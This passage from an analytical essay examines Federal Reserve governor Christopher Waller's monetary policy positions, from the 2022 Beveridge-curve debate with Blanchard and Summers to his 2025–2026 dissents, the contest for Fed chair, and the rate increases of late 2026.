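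Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, had set out the opposing case that same month with Alex Domash and the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers. Their strongest evidence came from data going back to the 1950s, which included several substantial falls in vacancies. Summers and Domash (2022) wrote that there had "never been a historical example" of such a fall without a significant rise in unemployment.

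They also estimated that the labor market's efficiency at matching people to jobs had dropped 20 percent since before the pandemic, perhaps because of telework and because more workers were changing the kind of job they did (Horwich 2022, *U.S. job matching holds up, keeping a soft landing in sight*). Worse matching moves the whole curve outward, so unemployment is higher at any given vacancy rate. It also raises the "natural" rate of unemployment, the rate at which the labor market puts no upward pressure on inflation.

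Blanchard gave figures for this in a September 2022 debate, which Daniel (2022) covered for Fortune in *Two of the world's greatest economists disagree on whether you have to*. He thought the natural rate had risen from 3.5 percent to between 4.5 and 5 percent. Because wages and prices were already pushing each other up and people were starting to expect higher inflation, he argued, unemployment would have to rise above the natural rate, to about 6 percent. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, arguing the other side, forecast that unemployment would peak at 4 percent. Money and Banking's *Can vacancies plunge without a significant rise of unemployment?* independently estimated the full-employment rate at between 4.8 and 6.3 percent, using curves going back to 1950.

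Figura and Waller objected to how Blanchard and his two coauthors had built their curve. The three had rearranged the matching formula and held the number of hires fixed, which left out separations. They had also used hires to measure two different things. If only matching improved, firms would hire more people with the same vacancies and unemployment, but Blanchard's method would count the extra hires as a sign that workers were moving between industries.

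Simon Mongey, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, made the related criticism that if you assume hiring doesn't vary with how tight the labor market is, the low number of hires per vacancy in 2022 looks like bad matching, when it is just what a shortage of job seekers would produce. Horwich reported that by Mongey's own measure, matching was back near its pre-pandemic level.

Figura and Waller accepted that a soft landing would be unprecedented, but so was a vacancy rate of 7 percent. In earlier expansions, a fall of 2.5 percentage points would have left the vacancy rate at or below 2 percent, a level typical of very weak labor markets. This answers the objection that past experience rules out a soft landing, but it isn't positive evidence for one. Their estimates came from years when the vacancy rate was never near 7 percent, so they were assuming that the formula would still hold at that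 level.

Their calculation shows how much unemployment rises if the vacancy rate falls to 4.6 percent, but not whether that fall is enough to bring inflation back to 2 percent. The argument about slopes tends to hide this gap. If Blanchard was right about the natural rate, vacancies might have to fall much further, down to the flat part of the curve where Waller's own model predicts heavy job losses. On 1 August, Blanchard, Domash and Summers published a reply dismissing the soft landing as unfeasible, according to Central Banking's *Blanchard and Summers clash with Fed over soft landing*.

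### What happened

The FOMC raised the policy rate to a range of 5.25 to 5.5 percent by July 2023. Figura and Waller (2024) made an early check on their forecast in *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us about the Likelihood of Soft Landings?* The vacancy rate had fallen by a little over 20 percent from its peak. Their model implied that unemployment would rise by 0.6 percentage points, and it had risen by 0.2. By then they had revised the model, with σ at 0.38 and a higher separation rate, and it now predicted a rise of 0.85 points if the vacancy rate fell all the way from 7 to 4.6 percent.

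Their data stopped in September 2023, when the vacancy rate had fallen only about halfway to the level in their original example, so the rest of the fall is a better test. By July 2024 the rate had reached that level, about 4.6 percent, and unemployment was 4.3 percent on the first estimate, 0.7 points higher than in March 2022 and within the range they had given. Unemployment got no higher that year, and there was no recession. Blanchard's 6 percent was much too high, and Hatzius's 4 percent was closer. Inflation on the Fed's preferred measure, the personal consumption expenditures price index, fell from nearly 7 percent in mid-2022 to a little over 2 percent in September 2024, then edged up to about 2.6 percent in December.

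This settles one part of the dispute. A large fall in vacancies did not require a large rise in unemployment, as Waller had argued when many prominent economists said the opposite. Figura and Waller found similar patterns in all four regions of the United States and in Britain, Canada and Australia, but these aren't really independent tests because all these places had just been through the same pandemic.

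It is harder to say whether Waller was right for the right reason. Barlevy, Faberman and colleagues (2023), in *The Shifting Reasons for Beveridge-Curve Shifts*, attribute the curve's recent movements to workers' eagerness to switch jobs. When a firm fills an opening by hiring from a competitor, no unemployed person gets that job. If many of the extra vacancies in 2022 were of this kind, they could disappear without affecting unemployment much, whatever the slope of the curve. Quits returned to their pre-pandemic level as vacancies fell, but that fits both explanations.

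Separations also fell slightly, which Figura and Waller had not expected. They thought this was the likely reason unemployment rose less than predicted by 2023. They suggested that employers who had struggled to hire were now reluctant to let people go, or that a burst of pandemic job changes had ended. The next soft landing will be harder if the end of those job changes was the main reason separations fell.

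The fall in inflation is the weakest part of the case for the Beveridge curve, because so much else changed at the same time. Supply chains recovered, energy prices fell from their 2022 peaks, and more people joined the labor force, including many immigrants. Waller had named supply constraints as a cause of inflation all along and hoped they would ease. Blanchard had also said in September 2022 that the pressure on wages and prices might go away if commodity prices fell far enough, though he thought this unlikely. Wage growth did slow as vacancies fell, as Waller's argument requires, so the labor market probably helped reduce inflation. But nobody can tell from this episode how much inflation would have fallen if supply had stayed as bad as it was in 2022.

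### The half-point cut of September 2024

Waller was slow to call for lower rates. In February 2024, after an unexpectedly high inflation report, he said there was no rush to cut. But his argument for raising rates also implied that increases would become dangerous at some point. He had warned in January that unemployment would rise much faster once the vacancy rate fell below about 4.5 percent. By the summer the vacancy rate had nearly fallen that far, and on the 2022 estimates a further fall of 2.4 points would raise unemployment more than twice as much as the first 2.4-point fall.

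On 6 September he said in a speech at Notre Dame, his old university, that the time had come to cut. He said he had favored large early increases in 2022 and would favor large early cuts if the data justified them. Twelve days later the FOMC lowered the policy rate by 50 basis points, to a range of 4.75 to 5 percent, and Waller voted in favor. Michelle Bowman, another Trump appointee, wanted a quarter-point cut and became the first governor to dissent since 2005. Waller explained afterward that inflation had been falling faster than he expected, with core inflation below 2 percent over the previous four months.

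The cut came seven weeks before a presidential election, with a Democrat in the White House, and Trump had said in July that the Fed should not cut before the vote. Waller's support for it suggests that he was not trying to please Trump, who had appointed him.

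## Dissents, the contest for Fed chair and the turn to rate increases, 2025–2026

The FOMC cut rates twice more in late 2024, to a range of 4.25 to 4.5 percent, and then paused. Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and soon demanded further cuts. Waller, who had never dissented before, did so three times over the next year.

| FOMC meeting | Decision | Policy rate afterward | Waller's vote |
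|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Hold, and shrink bond holdings more slowly | 4.25–4.5% | Against: no slowdown |
| May and June 2025 | Hold | 4.25–4.5% | For |
| July 2025 | Hold | 4.25–4.5% | Against: cut by 25 basis points |
| September 2025 | Cut by 25 basis points | 4–4.25% | For |
| October 2025 | Cut by 25 basis points | 3.75–4% | For |
| December 2025 | Cut by 25 basis points | 3.5–3.75% | For |
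| January 2026 | Hold | 3.5–3.75% | Against: cut by 25 basis points |
| March, April, June and July 2026 | Hold | 3.5–3.75% | For |
| September 2026 | Raise by 25 basis points | 3.75–4% | For |
| October 2026 | Hold | 3.75–4% | For |

### The three dissents

The first dissent, in March 2025, was over how fast the Fed should shrink its bond holdings. Since 2022 it had been letting some bonds mature without replacing them, which drains reserves from the banking system. The committee lowered the monthly limit on Treasury bonds it would let mature this way from $25 billion to $5 billion. Waller agreed with holding the policy rate but wanted to keep the old pace, because banks still had over $3 trillion in reserves and he saw no sign of a shortage. If anything, he favored slightly tighter policy than his colleagues did, while Trump wanted it looser.

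In June he voted with everyone else to hold rates, and two days later he told CNBC that a cut could come as early as July. He made his full case in a speech on 17 July, arguing that tariffs would raise prices only once and that private hiring had almost stalled. On 30 July he and Michelle Bowman dissented in favor of a quarter-point cut, the first time since 1993 that two governors had dissented at the same meeting. Two days later the government lowered its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000.

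The committee then cut rates by a quarter point at each of its last three meetings of 2025, and Waller voted for all three cuts. Stephen Miran, who had joined the Board in September while on leave from his job as Trump's chief economic adviser, dissented each time in favor of a half-point cut. In November, Waller endorsed a cut at the December meeting (Meenan, *Fed Governor Chris Waller Endorses Rate Cut at Next FOMC Meeting*, 2025). He called another cut good "risk management" and said that high rates were hurting low- and middle-income consumers (Bloomberg, *Fed's Waller Backs Another Cut as Job Market Nears 'Stall Speed'*, 2025).

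In January 2026 the committee stopped cutting rates, and Waller and Miran dissented in favor of a quarter-point cut. Waller (2026) gave his reasons two days later in *Statement by Governor Christopher J. Waller*.

He first pointed to weak job growth. Employers had added just under 600,000 jobs in 2025, compared with an average of about 1.9 million a year over the previous decade, and he expected revisions to show almost no growth. "Zero. Zip. Nada," he wrote. He accepted that the supply of workers had fallen, but he thought demand was also weak, because employers were reluctant to hire and some had told him they planned layoffs. The unemployment rate had just fallen slightly but was still higher than in mid-2025.

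He then argued that policy should "look through" the tariff effect that had pushed inflation above target. If tariffs add 1 percent to the general price level in a year when prices would otherwise have risen 2 percent, measured inflation is about 3 percent for that year and then returns to 2 percent, although prices stay higher. Interest rates take many months to work, so an increase meant to fight the tariff effect would do most of its damage to employment after the effect had passed. Waller said this argument depends on inflation expectations staying anchored. If businesses and workers start to expect 3 percent inflation, they build it into prices and wages, and the higher inflation no longer goes away by itself.

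Waller estimated that inflation, excluding the effects of tariffs, was just above 2 percent. With inflation near target and a weak labor market, he thought the policy rate should be close to neutral. The median FOMC participant estimated the neutral rate at 3 percent, so a range of 3.5 to 3.75 percent was 50 to 75 basis points above neutral. His preferred cut would have closed only a third to a half of that gap.

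He was right about job growth, which the government's annual revision in February reduced to 181,000 for 2025, or about 15,000 a month. His comparison with the previous decade was less convincing, because much lower immigration meant that the economy needed far fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The other two numbers in his argument, the neutral rate and what inflation would have been without tariffs, were estimates of things nobody can observe. If the neutral rate was really 3.5 percent, policy was already about where he wanted it.

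### The contest for chair

Jerome Powell's term as chair was due to end in May 2026. In October 2025, Scott Bessent confirmed a shortlist of five: Waller, Bowman, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett, the former Fed governor Kevin Warsh, and Rick Rieder of the investment firm BlackRock. Waller had said in July that he would serve if the president asked him.

Trump interviewed Waller in December. At a conference for chief executives on December 17, Waller said he would stress to the president the importance of central bank independence. FXStreet's *Fed's Waller* (2025) reported that he also said the Fed should keep cutting rates because the job market was weak, but that there was no rush. That evening, Trump said in a televised address that he would choose a chair who believed in much lower interest rates.

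On 30 January 2026 Trump chose Warsh, a member of the Board from 2006 to 2011 who was known then for worrying about inflation. More recently Warsh had argued for lower rates and a smaller Fed balance sheet. Trump announced the choice two days after Waller's dissent, the same day Waller published his reasons for dissenting.

### Were the dissents bids for the job?

Some market commentators saw the dissents as bids for the Fed chair. Before the July 2025 meeting, Michael Feroli, the chief US economist at JPMorgan, wrote that dissents by Waller and Bowman would be more about auditioning for chair than about the economy. Candidates had an incentive to dissent, because Trump was openly looking for someone who would lower rates. A dissent puts a candidate's view on the public record without changing the outcome, as long as the majority is secure.

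The timing of the January dissent also looks bad. Waller had said six weeks earlier that there was no rush to cut rates, and unemployment had since fallen slightly. Yet he wanted a cut at the next meeting, when Trump was about to choose a new Fed chair. He voted to hold rates at the first meeting after losing the contest.

However, Waller held the underlying view before he became a candidate. He said in February 2025, months before the shortlist existed, that he favored looking through tariffs, and he had supported a half-point cut in September 2024, when a Democrat was president. Revised jobs figures later supported his reading of the labor market in both July and January. He also passed up chances to please Trump. He never joined Miran in voting for a half-point cut, and on the day of Trump's address he said there was no rush to cut rates, which a candidate who cared only about the job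 would have been unlikely to do.

His silence on cuts after January also has an innocent explanation. War with Iran had driven up energy prices by the March meeting, giving any governor a reason to wait.

The economic reasons are enough to explain why Waller wanted lower rates, but they explain less well why he dissented. In 2021 he had called in speeches for a faster end to bond purchases and still voted with the majority, so he did not always dissent when he disagreed. Ambition might have made him more willing to dissent in 2025. But his first dissent, in March, could not have helped him with Trump, and Bowman had already ended the governors' long run of unanimous votes the previous September. The charge of ambition is plausible as a partial explanation for the July and January votes, but there is no direct evidence for it.

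### From cuts to a warning about inflation

Waller changed his position publicly on 22 May 2026, in a speech in Frankfurt. He said that the labor market was in balance and no longer his chief concern, that price increases were spreading, and that the Fed was entering a sixth year of missing its inflation target, according to investingLive's *Fed's Waller is speaking and his comments are more hawkish* (2026). He did not yet want a rate increase, but he wanted the committee to drop its "easing bias," the wording in its statements that suggested the next move would be a cut.

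Trump, who had spent months pressing the Fed for much lower rates, was due to swear in Warsh that same day. Waller said that anyone who looked at the data and still talked of cutting rates by September "can't be serious as a central banker," according to American Banker's *As inflation rises, Fed's Waller ready to drop 'easing bias'*.

The committee left the rate unchanged in June, at Warsh's first meeting as chair. By then inflation on the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index was above 4 percent (Quartz, 2026). On 13 July Waller told business economists in New York that the Fed could not simply stare at inflation "until it melts before our withering gaze." He doubted that the current policy rate could bring core inflation back to 2 percent if it kept rising. He said he was determined not to repeat the Fed's slow response in 2021, but added in *Monetary policy at a crossroads* that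 the desire to avoid past mistakes "is often the author of new ones." He was also determined not to tighten too much and risk a recession, according to the Federal Reserve's text of the speech.

The investment firm PIMCO noted that Waller was the first voting member to publicly set out the conditions under which he would support a rate increase in 2026. This is better evidence of his independence than any of his votes that year, because he spoke before there was a majority to join and proposed the opposite of what the president wanted.

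The next day, the consumer price index (CPI), a separate measure that the government publishes earlier than the PCE index, showed no increase in core prices in June. Waller supported the committee's decision on 29 July to hold interest rates because he saw the first hints that inflation was slowing.

### The case for patience, and the September increase

On 3 September, Waller (2026) said in *The Economic Outlook and Some Comments on My Policy Communication* that he was inclined to hold rates again if August's data were good. PCE prices had risen 3.7 percent over twelve months, or 3.3 percent without food and energy. Because the twelve-month rate still included price jumps from the previous autumn, he looked at the three-month rate, which for core inflation had fallen from 4.76 percent in February to 3.05 percent in July. He thought most of the tariff effect had passed through, and his fear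 that energy costs would spread to many other prices had not come true.

He also discounted part of July's increase, though he said in the same speech that he did not like throwing out categories. About half of the increase came from "nonmarket services," for which statisticians estimate a price because nobody pays one directly. Waller had objected to these estimates before, and he expected a pending change in how the government measured some financial fees to lower inflation by a few tenths of a point. There is a case for preferring observed prices, but his approach was close to what he had warned against in October 2021, when he admitted that setting aside awkward prices had led him to underestimate inflation.

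Waller said in the speech that if he turned out to be wrong, it might not take much inflation to move him toward a rate increase, because he judged policy to be only slightly restrictive. He compared himself to a baseball umpire, whose strike zone need not be perfect as long as the players know roughly where it is and it doesn't keep moving.

Inflation in August was higher than he had hoped. Core CPI rose 0.3 percent that month, an annual rate of about 3.7 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for 15–16 September record staff estimates of 3.8 percent for PCE inflation and 3.4 percent for core, both higher than a year earlier. The staff mostly blamed past tariffs, higher energy and input costs, and technology goods, whose prices the AI data center boom had pushed up. Hiring had also picked up notably.

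The committee raised the policy rate by a quarter point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates* (Mueller, 2026) reported that the vote was unanimous, and *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the increase was the first in three years. Waller had said what would make him vote for an increase, the data met the condition, and he voted for it within two weeks. His advance commitment is more informative about him than a unanimous vote that included the president's own choice for chair, because outsiders could catch him if he changed his standard.

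### What changed between January and September

The labor market had improved, though by less than the change in Waller's language suggests. In January he had called job growth near zero unhealthy, but in September he called an average of 60,000 jobs a month satisfactory because it was enough to keep up with a slowly growing labor force. At that pace employers would add 720,000 jobs in a year, far below the 1.9 million he had used as his yardstick in January. The unemployment rate is a better guide than job growth when immigration changes this much. It had fallen to 4.1 percent, from an average of about 4.4 percent in the second half of 2025, which supports his conclusion that jobs were no longer the main worry.

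Inflation had changed more. In January Waller had believed that inflation was close to 2 percent excluding the effect of tariffs, and that it would reach 2 percent. This was too optimistic, although he could not have foreseen the war's effect on energy prices. Core inflation was still above 3 percent after most of the tariff effect should have passed, but the new shocks make it impossible to say whether he was right that this effect would fade on its own.

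In both months, Waller believed that a central bank can ignore a temporary rise in prices only while people continue to expect low inflation, but he became less confident that this condition held. In September he still saw no significant increase in longer-term inflation expectations. By mid-November he worried that businesses were getting used to inflation of 3 percent.

### The October pause and the call for half a point

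On 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, the committee held the rate at 3.75 to 4 percent. Waller voted to hold, while Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, and Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump was trying to fire, wanted another quarter-point increase (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* that officials had signaled another increase was likely by the end of the year.

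Waller had voted to raise rates only seven weeks before the election, which makes it less likely that the hold just before it was a favor to the president's party. He explained that the Fed's earlier signals had led investors to expect increases, which had already tightened financial conditions. In London on 10 November, he said the exact timing of each increase therefore mattered less than delivering them within a reasonable time, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Waller calls for further rate increases to lower inflation* (2026). If the Fed failed to follow through, he reasoned, market rates would fall and undo the tightening. He had used similar reasoning to defend the Fed's slow start in 2021 and 2022.

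In the same speech he said he would support a quarter-point increase in December even if inflation eased. He said the committee should consider half a point if core CPI rose by around 0.3 percent or more in October, as it had in the previous two months, because a smaller move "would put our credibility at risk." EconoTimes' *Waller Backs a December Fed Rate Increase Even if Inflation Eases* (2026) also reported his evidence that inflation was broad: in September, more than 70 percent of the service prices in the core PCE index were rising faster than 3 percent a year. A few hours later the government announced that core CPI had risen exactly 0.3 percent in October, as EconoTimes' *Waller Backs Quarter-Point December Hike as Core CPI Meets Half-Point Threshold* (2026) noted.

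On 18 November he went further, saying on CNBC that the Fed probably needed a half-point increase in December unless it clearly signaled another increase for January, and that it might have to "shock people," according to Inquisitr's *Christopher Waller says Fed needs January signal or half-point hike* (2026). He said people were starting to think of 3 percent inflation as normal, which was his own interpretation of how businesses were behaving. In September, market and survey measures of longer-term expectations had still been consistent with the 2 percent target.

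In Marketplace's *Why would the Fed consider a half-percentage-point hike in December?* (2026), Preston Mui, an economist at the research group Employ America, linked Waller's position to Warsh's decision to stop telling the public where rates were heading. Two quarter-point increases can have much the same effect as one half-point increase, but only if people know the second is coming. Without that guidance, Mui said, the Fed may need more dramatic moves to show its intentions. Waller had agreed with Warsh in September that forward guidance, meaning a commitment to a path for rates whatever the data show, was not appropriate at the time. Yet his defense of the October pause depended on investors believing that increases were coming, and in November he wanted the Fed either to promise another increase or to move by half a point at once.

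His change of pace is also hard to justify by the data alone. Two of the three monthly readings of 0.3 percent were for August and September, before the October vote. If the committee had raised the rate by a quarter point then, as Cook and Hammack wanted, another quarter point in December would have brought it to 4.25 to 4.5 percent, where his half-point increase would put it. Waller could reply that the third reading showed inflation was stuck, and that markets had tightened financial conditions somewhat in the meantime. Still, for all his worry about being late again, he had not voted for an increase in October.

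As of 5 December 2026, the FOMC was next due to meet on 8–9 December. When Waller spoke on CNBC, futures markets were fully pricing in a quarter-point increase.
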